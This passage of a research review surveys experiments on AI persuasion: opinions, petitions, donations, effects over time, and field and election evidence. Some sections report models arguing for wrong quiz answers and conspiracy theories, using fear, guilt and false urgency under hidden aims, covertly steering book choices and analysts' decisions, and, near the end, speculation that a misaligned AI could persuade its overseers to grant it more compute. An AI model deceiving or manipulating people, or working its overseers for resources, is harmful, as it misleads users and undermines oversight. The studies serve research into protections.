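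The number of claims explains the tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters less well. The slowed AI made about 12 claims in a conversation, while the figures for coaching imply that the debaters made only four or five, even though their messages were about as long. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the AI should still have won by a few points. There is a weak sign of the same problem in the researchers' own model. When it includes the slowed AI, it estimates that humans are 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI at an equal number of claims, although the interval narrowly includes zero. Perhaps people do something in a short message that partly makes up for having fewer facts, or perhaps AI's speed and length help it in some other way.

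Part of the difficulty is that no condition changed only the number of claims. Slowing the AI also shortened its messages and made people wait. When the researchers analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, which is some evidence that the effect isn't due to length alone.

Even if claims do cause the effect, Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell how from their data. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, such as the cost of a policy for someone who worries about tax. Or people might assume, without weighing the claims, that a position with so many facts behind it must be sound. Only the first two explanations involve the kind of reasoning that makes persuasion rational.

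### Why more persuasive models were less accurate

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). One would expect this if false claims also persuade people. Suppose one persuader makes 20 claims, all accurate, and another makes 30, of which 20 are accurate. If the second is more persuasive, the number of accurate claims can't explain why, because both made 20.

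The participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. People whose partners made a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI model that could search the web, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

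- With instructions to use facts and evidence, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions.
- The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 pp lower.
- Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 pp in the open models.
- In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

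The evidence suggests that lying did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Across all the conditions, false claims added no persuasive effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims. For example, a model that has used up the well-known facts about hospital waiting times may then supply figures that merely sound right.

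But accuracy and persuasiveness don't always trade off. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. In the 2026 contests, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Listeners rarely notice the difference, so developers and the companies that use their models are largely responsible for making sure the claims are true.

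Experiments in which false claims led to false beliefs or to worse financial choices are the subject of the next section.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

People can agree with a cause without acting on it, so five of the researchers behind the 2026 contests tested whether AI could get people to take political action. Their two further experiments, released in April 2026, involved 14,779 people in the UK. AI models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address, which went to the organisation running the petition.

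Conversations with the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. If 30 people in 100 would have signed anyway, about 50 would sign after talking to the AI. This is a large effect, though signing a petition takes only a minute and costs nothing.

The experiments also measured changes in opinion, but there was no sign that these predicted changes in behaviour. Instructions that were good at winning agreement weren't reliably better at winning signatures. Facts about the issue again had an advantage in changing opinions but showed no advantage in getting people to act. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight other approaches, such as asking people to plan when they would act or to imagine regretting not acting, and found only small differences between them.

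This limits what we can conclude from studies of opinion, including the claim-density account. If a chatbot moves a saver's opinion of a fund by 10 points, we can't predict from that whether she will buy it. The change in opinion could overstate or understate the effect on her decision, since an approach that barely changes what she thinks might still get her to buy.

Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for this in their fourth experiment, which used real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves.

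Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21p per person), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percentage points (about 7p). The AI got more people to donate than the canvassers did, by 6.0 percentage points, but a larger part of its advantage came from getting donors to give more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

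The canvassers' usual work may have prepared them poorly for this test, because they had to type and much of their skill may lie in voice and manner. Participants were also giving away part of an unexpected £1, which they hadn't planned to spend. The result is good evidence that AI can get people to act during a conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can get them to set up a monthly direct debit or transfer $20,000.

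### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again one month after the first experiment in their 2025 study. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so an effect of 10 percentage points would have shrunk to about 4.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments of the 2026 contests, a median of 10 months after their conversations. They added the results to their paper in a November 2026 revision, which also changed its title. Among the people resurveyed, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp.

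About 85% of AI's effect had therefore disappeared. The remainder is still evidence that participants hadn't only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since an effect produced that way would be unlikely to last for months. AI's effect also didn't fade faster than the humans', as it might have if people had been too overwhelmed by AI's long messages to think about them.

About four and a half months later, participants in that experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave measurably more than the control group.

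The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, so the follow-up results deserve a little more caution. But they used the same statistical models as before, and in the first three experiments, people who had talked to an AI were as likely to answer the follow-up survey as people who had talked to a human.

How much the fading matters depends on the decision. Someone persuaded for only an hour could still transfer their savings or buy something, and that would not automatically be undone when the effect faded. An election campaign would need to reach voters shortly before they vote, or talk to them repeatedly. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

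### Conditions that limit the results

All the conversations took place in text, which suits AI because it can send a page before a person has typed a sentence. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues also prevented people from typing while they waited for a reply and from pasting in text, so that nobody could borrow an AI's answers. A human fundraiser with a file of prepared paragraphs might do better. The human persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to their listeners, and a friend or family doctor might do better too.

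The UK participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who had set aside time to take part. Outside an experiment, people can close the window as soon as a chatbot starts arguing about immigration, and few may choose to spend 14 minutes on the conversation. An eight-week field experiment, described in a later section, gives some idea of what happens without those conditions.

The AI models had also been told to persuade, in most cases using the most effective method found in earlier research. Without such instructions, they might be much less persuasive.

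## Experiments in which AI led people to false beliefs or worse choices

To test whether AI can harm the people it persuades, researchers need an outcome that can be wrong or bad for the person, such as a quiz answer, a belief that the evidence contradicts, or a purchase. A change of mind about nuclear power doesn't necessarily show harm, because well-informed people disagree about it. Researchers can also count how often a model uses manipulative methods, whether or not the methods work.

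### A quiz with money at stake

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans, most of whom took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some questions tested general knowledge, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Others included an invented option, such as a question about whether the Incan or the fictitious "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language.

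A fifth of the quiz takers were assigned to work alone. The rest chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. For each question, the software randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so everyone received both good and bad advice. The researchers warned the quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful and barred them from searching the web. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each won £10, twice the fee for taking part.

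| Share of answers that were correct | Alone | With a human | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Partner argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

When the AI argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as when a human did. If nobody switched from a wrong answer to the right one, the AI changed about one in five right answers to wrong ones. Part of the drop came from very easy questions. Without the 12 that more than 90% of people got right alone, it was 10.9 points.

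People who talked to the AI were also more confident, rating their confidence at 78.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 66.5 for people working alone. But the effects of good and bad advice on accuracy roughly cancelled out. The average of the two figures in the table is about 69%, no better than for people working alone.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. People may have learned to discount the AI's advice, and 91% of them correctly guessed that they were talking to an AI. The human persuaders' success rate stayed about the same throughout the quiz, even though they also had to argue for some wrong answers.

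Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that deception lowered people's earnings, but the loss is hard to quantify because a wrong answer reduced someone's chance of winning £10 rather than costing a fixed sum. The study also had no group that received only bad advice, whose winnings could be compared with those of people working alone.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. An AI model then argued either for the theory or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

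For the first experiment, the researchers removed almost all the safeguards from GPT-4o. Participants' belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o produced similar changes (a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9) and promoted the theories just as readily. The experiments had no control group that talked about something else, but the researchers note that such groups barely changed their beliefs in earlier studies.

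Large changes in belief more often favoured the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory more often produced a small increase in belief.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used four newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence.

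| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it did so | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21.4% | 3.6% |

Costello and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-5.2 "almost entirely refused" to promote conspiracies. This slightly overstates the result, because GPT-5.2 promoted them in about a fifth of conversations. It refused outright in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%, which explains why belief fell. The other three models followed the instruction to promote conspiracies nearly every time. These results don't show whether a model would promote a conspiracy theory unasked.

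Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most of the four models, though a much smaller share of its claims were false than for Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro. A model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context, like the adviser who describes only a fund's five best years. In the three GPT-4o experiments, belief rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour went from 49 to 99 after talking to GPT-4o, then to 10 after the correction. But the correction came immediately and addressed the specific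 claims known to be false, and a person misled outside an experiment would be unlikely to get one like it.

People were also less willing to spread a theory than to believe it. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the percentage of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for it, that percentage rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Perhaps people worry about their reputation when they post something that may be false.

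It is less clear how people feel about an AI that misleads them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it argued against them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, they reported better ratings for the AI that argued against conspiracy theories.

### Manipulative methods in policy, finance and health

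Akbulut and colleagues measured how often an AI used manipulative methods, which they treat as a sign of process harm, and separately measured whether it changed what people believed or did. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro talked to participants about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements while covertly trying to promote one side. In one condition, the researchers also told it to manipulate participants.

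A second AI model searched the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden aim. These figures cover only the policy experiments, because the researchers had checked the second model's accuracy only on policy conversations. We therefore don't know how often Gemini would pressure someone choosing a fund.

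The 8.8% rate applies to individual replies, and each conversation included at least five. If the cues were spread at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, since cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

Gemini had its strongest effects in finance. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. Those who talked to the AI were more likely than the control group to change their minds in the direction it promoted and to stake the bonus. The effects were weakest in health. The AI didn't make people significantly more willing to consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. When it had only the hidden aim, it was less likely than the control materials to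 strengthen people's existing preferences.

The control group read cards that also argued for one side. "Efficacy" in this study therefore means how much more effective a conversation with the AI was than one-sided cards, and it includes ordinary persuasion. If a participant asks Gemini how a fund makes its money, gets a clear and accurate answer, and decides to invest, that decision counts towards efficacy as much as one made in a panic over a false deadline. The weak results in health may also be partly due to unusually convincing cards, which the researchers presented as focus group reviews.

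To isolate the effect of manipulation, researchers would need to compare a manipulative AI with one that argued honestly for the same option. The closest comparison here is between the AI told to manipulate people and the AI given only the hidden aim. In the policy experiments, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but had no clear effect on what people believed or did. The instructions did make the AI better at strengthening beliefs in the finance experiments and at changing minds in the health experiments. So there is some evidence that manipulation made the AI more persuasive, but not consistently.

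Results for the individual cues were just as inconsistent. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the AI's favour, while maligning other people or groups was associated with more. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in the UK may be a poor guide to results in India.

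### Steering people towards sponsored books

A chatbot can be instructed to recommend some products over others. To test how well this works, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

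Among people who used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, which wasn't a significant increase. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. Results were similar across the five AI models they used.

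The chatbots promoted the sponsored books partly by adding caveats to descriptions of other books far more often than to those of sponsored ones, or by describing the other books briefly and flatly. Both tactics predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. The chatbots rarely made outright fabrications. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, and that fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing. Even with those instructions, the chatbot got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book.

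To see whether people valued the books they had chosen, the researchers offered them $1 instead. Roughly a third kept the book, and this share didn't differ significantly between the search engine and the persuasive chatbots. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real interest in the books. But the software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the rest, and people may have lost little by choosing one. The experiment didn't test poor or overpriced products, which companies have more reason to pay a chatbot to promote.

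After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could have been due to chance.

### How well protections worked

Researchers have tested several ways to protect people during a conversation. The outcomes differ, so the figures below are comparable only within each row.

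| Protection | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments | Rise in belief in a conspiracy theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| A "Sponsored" label and a warning | People who chose a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% |
| A warning that AI can have motives to persuade | Change in political attitudes | 8.4 points | About half as much |
| Pointing out manipulative tactics as they occur | Shift in belief towards the AI's harmful aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |

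When Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to be accurate, the share of its claims for a conspiracy theory that were explicitly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. The instruction made the AI less persuasive for conspiracy theories, partly because in some conversations it looked for accurate evidence and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as without the instruction. Its remaining persuasive effect came mostly from true claims that gave a false impression, which an instruction to avoid falsehoods doesn't prevent.

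The main weakness of this protection is that it depends on whoever writes the chatbot's instructions, and a fraudster won't tell it to be accurate. GPT-5.2 resisted without such an instruction, so a developer can apparently build some protection into the model itself, where a broker using it can't remove it by deleting a line from the instructions. But someone able to train a model further can remove its safeguards, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

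Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books throughout. The reduction of 5.7 percentage points wasn't statistically significant. Even with the labels, shoppers correctly identified few of the promoted books when the researchers asked about bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot talked about the books.

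A warning worked better against political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. The participants then talked to a model that tried to change their views on housing or another political issue. The warnings reduced the change in attitude by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%), but the pooled reduction in points was only about 2 on a 100-point scale. People's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which is encouraging because a warning that made people distrust everything would also lead them to reject good advice.

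The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it tested attitudes rather than factual beliefs. Warnings might have helped shoppers less because a shopper facing thousands of unfamiliar books has little to go on except the chatbot's descriptions, while a voter can fall back on opinions they have held for years. A more specific warning, which told people which side the AI would argue for, worked no better than the general one.

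The largest reduction came from the interface that Smith and colleagues designed to expose manipulation as it happens. It could show the chatbot's tactics only because the researchers had made the chatbot plan each one before writing and had given the interface access to those plans. When they tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. Outside the laboratory, the company running the chatbot would be best placed to supply the hidden plans, but it might want to conceal the manipulation.

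People also didn't openly resist much, even when they could see the interface. They simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Their beliefs still moved much less, so people can be protected from a manipulative chatbot without confronting it. The interface lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than it lowered their willingness to follow its advice.

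### Which experiments measured a loss

The quiz comes closest to measuring a loss to the person. People got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right, and each wrong answer reduced their chance of winning £10. But they couldn't look anything up, which most people can do before making an important decision.

The conspiracy experiments measured false beliefs, such as those about who carried out the 9/11 attacks. Such a belief is a mistake even if it never harms the believer, but nobody followed participants to see whether they acted on it. In the book experiment, people's choices shifted in a sponsor's favour, but the study did not find that they ended up with a worse book.

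The other studies measured only proxies for harm. The funds and supplements in the Google DeepMind experiments were invented, and the AI sometimes argued for the safer fund, so following its advice could have been sensible. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. Smith and colleagues gave their chatbot a harmful aim, such as nudging someone towards risky financial decisions, but measured only how much people agreed with a statement afterwards.

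Smith and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. This is closer to the saver's case, but making a decision in an experiment isn't the same as moving $20,000, and evidence of losses that large will have to come from outside the laboratory.

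## Whether the experimental results carry over to ordinary life

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) call this "enforced exposure" in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* and say that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. Such experiments measure a chatbot's capability to persuade when researchers give it the opportunity. In ordinary life, the saver can ignore a message about the fund, in which case the quality of its arguments makes no difference.

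### The exposure argument

The case for doubting that the results carry over has five steps:

1. A chatbot can persuade someone only if they agree to a conversation.
2. They have to pay attention for long enough to take in what it writes.
3. A rival message, from another campaign or a friend, must not cancel the effect.
4. They have to keep the new view until they act on it.
5. Experiments secure the conversation and the attention, leave out rivals, and usually measure opinions within minutes. They therefore overstate how much AI would influence people in ordinary life.

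Political scientists often divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose a campaign's messages reach one voter in a hundred and persuade one in ten of those. The campaign changes one mind per thousand voters. If its messages persuaded everyone who read them, it would change ten. If the same messages reached every voter but were no more persuasive, it would change a hundred. When few people see a message, a campaign can gain more by reaching more people than by making the message more persuasive.

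In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that reaching and persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, against $100 with traditional campaign methods. Simon (2026) cites this estimate in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. A chatbot produces arguments for almost nothing, so the modest saving suggests that most of the money is spent on finding people who will listen.

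Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks it is hard to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold. He expects these difficulties to limit helpful persuasion too, such as a chatbot's attempts to get people to quit smoking.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections provide a rough figure for the first step, getting people to engage. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that uses AI to text voters, told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that its more than 3 million messages had led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. A partner at the firm took this as a sign that people do engage, and that may be a good return on cheap text messages. But an experiment that recruits only willing participants leaves out the people who would ignore such a text.

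The third step is much stronger for elections than for private decisions. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out, but nobody runs an opposing campaign to keep the saver's money in her savings account.

The fourth step has some support, because AI's effect on opinions in the 2026 contests fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points over about ten months. However, it depends on people acting because their beliefs have changed. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) describes an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but barely changed how they explained inflation or how uncertain they were about it. Advice on what to do may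 therefore influence people without lastingly changing their opinions.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The most direct test of the argument is a field experiment by Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first group had a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
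- The second had an unmodified chatbot.
- The third had an unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

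Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. He reached this conclusion eight months after his own research had found AI persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported two survey experiments, with a combined sample of 19,145, in which AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

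The open conversation changed some people's minds about this policy, so the covert chatbot's small effect can't be explained by saying that nobody could be persuaded. But the comparison doesn't show why the covert chatbot did so badly. The policy may have come up too rarely, or the arguments may have been less persuasive because the chatbot had to disguise them.

Disguise probably explains part of why the covert effect in Kalla's experiment was about nine-tenths smaller than the open one. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to hide its intentions, it lost about half of its advantage over an ordinary search engine. The two outcomes aren't strictly comparable, but the larger drop in Kalla's experiment suggests that a lack of opportunities to argue also mattered.

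Covert influence can be strong when the subject comes up as part of the task. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel describes an Anthropic experiment in *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. In the experiment, 50 professional analysts used AI agents to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option an agent favoured, without the analysts' knowledge. They picked the agent's option 86% of the time. Analysts who already had a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Anthropic deliberately made the agents' preferences strong, so the influence may be weaker in everyday work.

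Kalla tested one economic policy, a subject people may have settled views on and seldom need a chatbot's help with. His result may not apply to questions that users raise because they want an answer, such as which fund to buy or whether to take a supplement. It also doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot brought the subject up, or if people had an openly persuasive conversation every week. The open conversation came at the end of his experiment, so its effect had probably had little time to fade. The gap between the two methods might narrow after a few months.

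### The search for AI persuasion in real campaigns

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts from these laboratory results that the best models now persuade better than the best humans. An analysis that pooled seven earlier studies, from 2023 to 2025, had found AI and humans about equal. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. If they worked as well in ordinary life as in experiments, he argues, we should be able to see the results, but he finds no evidence of them. His explanation is that an AI can win a debate with someone but can't make them listen.

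The 2026 midterms seem to support him. Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. More than 90% of that money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse. A Democratic strategist told KPBS that such advertisements may have failed because they were often absurd.

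This is weak evidence about chatbots. The advertisements were videos, while the experiments found that AI is most persuasive in conversation. An election result also can't show that an advertisement had no effect. Republicans faced widespread discontent and polls had predicted their defeat, and they might have done slightly worse without the advertisements.

The evidence on covert campaigns is more relevant to whether people see the messages at all. The analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they received came from within their own circles, CNA reports. Better-written posts wouldn't have helped much if few real voters saw them. But researchers can study only the campaigns they detect. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some interference may have gone unnoticed and that its targets have reasons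 to keep quiet about it.

*The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) examined WhatsApp data that people in Uttar Pradesh, India, donated around the 2024 general election. It estimates that AI generated at least 1.1% of the images. Most of these were harmless, such as greetings and devotional pictures. Campaigns had little reason to use AI for deception because crude edits were cheaper and more convincing. However, the election came before most of the recent experiments on conversation, and a cheap fake photograph is no substitute for a chatbot that can answer questions.

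*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), a preliminary analysis from Princeton, reports the answers 160 Americans got when they put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A small slant towards what someone already thinks is unlikely to change their vote, though it could make them more certain.

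Tadepalli's argument would be stronger if campaigns had used persuasive chatbots widely and failed. Katie Harbath, a technology consultant who used to work in Republican politics, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting with them. The lack of visible effects is some evidence that AI hasn't transformed elections, but it's weak evidence of what a well-funded attempt could do. Kalla's experiment is better evidence because he controlled who received the persuasion, so he didn't have to detect it afterwards.

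### How reach and persistence change the result

A large effect in an experiment can become a tiny one across a country. If 2% of the public talk to a persuasive AI and the lasting effect on them is 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, average opinion moves by 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.038 points.

The table below varies both figures. The immediate and ten-month effects come from the 2026 contests. The one-month effect is an assumed 40% of the immediate effect, roughly the share that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The reach figures, 8% and 40%, are CITP Blog's lowest and highest estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information.

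| Share of the public reached | Ten months later (1.9 points) | One month later (5.2 points) | Immediately (12.9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 8% | 0.15 | 0.42 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 2.08 | 5.16 |

The largest shift in the table is more than 130 times the smallest, although the AI is equally persuasive in both cases. A campaign could change the result of an election if it reached 40% of voters the day before, but would waste its money if it reached 2% of them long before.

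An ordinary campaign would struggle to reach 40% of the public, because all those people would have to talk to chatbots that argued for its side. The developer of a very popular chatbot might manage it by changing the model's instructions. But users would probably notice open campaigning, and Kalla's experiment suggests that covert arguments would have an effect far smaller than 12.9 points. If covert persuasion reached 40% of the public and moved 1% of those people from one side to the other, 0.4% of the public would switch sides.

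### When a small average effect can still matter

David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 US respondents switched their stated vote (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). In Canada and Poland it was about one in ten. Suppose a campaign reaches 20,000 of a million voters and one in 25 of them switches to its candidate from the only rival. Those 800 switches change the gap between the candidates by 1,600 votes, because each one takes a vote from the rival and adds one to the campaign's candidate. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, the gap changes by about 530 votes. That could decide a very close race, but not one with a margin of 1%, or 10,000 votes.

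AI agents can also start conversations, and they can make far more attempts than human volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that US campaigns now send billions of text messages each election cycle. At Vector Political's rate, a billion texts would lead to more than 11 million conversations. The real number would probably be much lower, since many texts would go to the same people and voters would tire of them. CBS News reports that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI. Such a rule might make the AI less persuasive, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade has this effect.

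Some people ask chatbots for voting advice. In a Yale University experiment that Asharq Al-Awsat describes, about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly consulted them about the midterms, and 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. After users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. These rates are much higher than in the Princeton audit, perhaps because the Yale participants could discuss their priorities at length. The experiment didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, and matching a candidate to someone's stated views may serve that person well. But these users had already agreed to the conversation and were paying attention, so the first two steps of the exposure argument don't apply to them.

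A chatbot that someone uses every day may gain influence that a stranger lacks. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which, over successive sessions, people felt closer to a chatbot, found it more competent and disclosed more about themselves, whether or not it was personalised. The results don't show that closeness caused the disclosure, or that either made people easier to persuade. Kalla's participants used their chatbot for eight weeks and their views barely changed, which counts against the idea that regular use is enough to make a chatbot persuasive. People who rely on a companion chatbot for emotional support might respond differently.

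National averages also matter less if the target is one person with a lot of power. An AI seeking more computing resources, for example, would only need to persuade whoever approves the budget. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online post, suggests that an advanced AI could influence a target's allies and most of what the target reads, so refusing to talk to it might not help. This is speculation about future systems, and it assumes the AI has access that people could refuse to give it. In the Anthropic experiment, a more modest example, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the farming programme when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when it didn't. Only 15% of the analysts acknowledged borrowing arguments from the agent, so a manager reading their reports would rarely have known where the reasoning came from.

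Finally, an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a million people discuss their savings with a chatbot and 100 of them each lose $20,000, the average loss is $2. The exposure argument is therefore much more reassuring about public opinion than about fraud, which can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores the advice or closes the chat.

### How developers disagreed about persuasion

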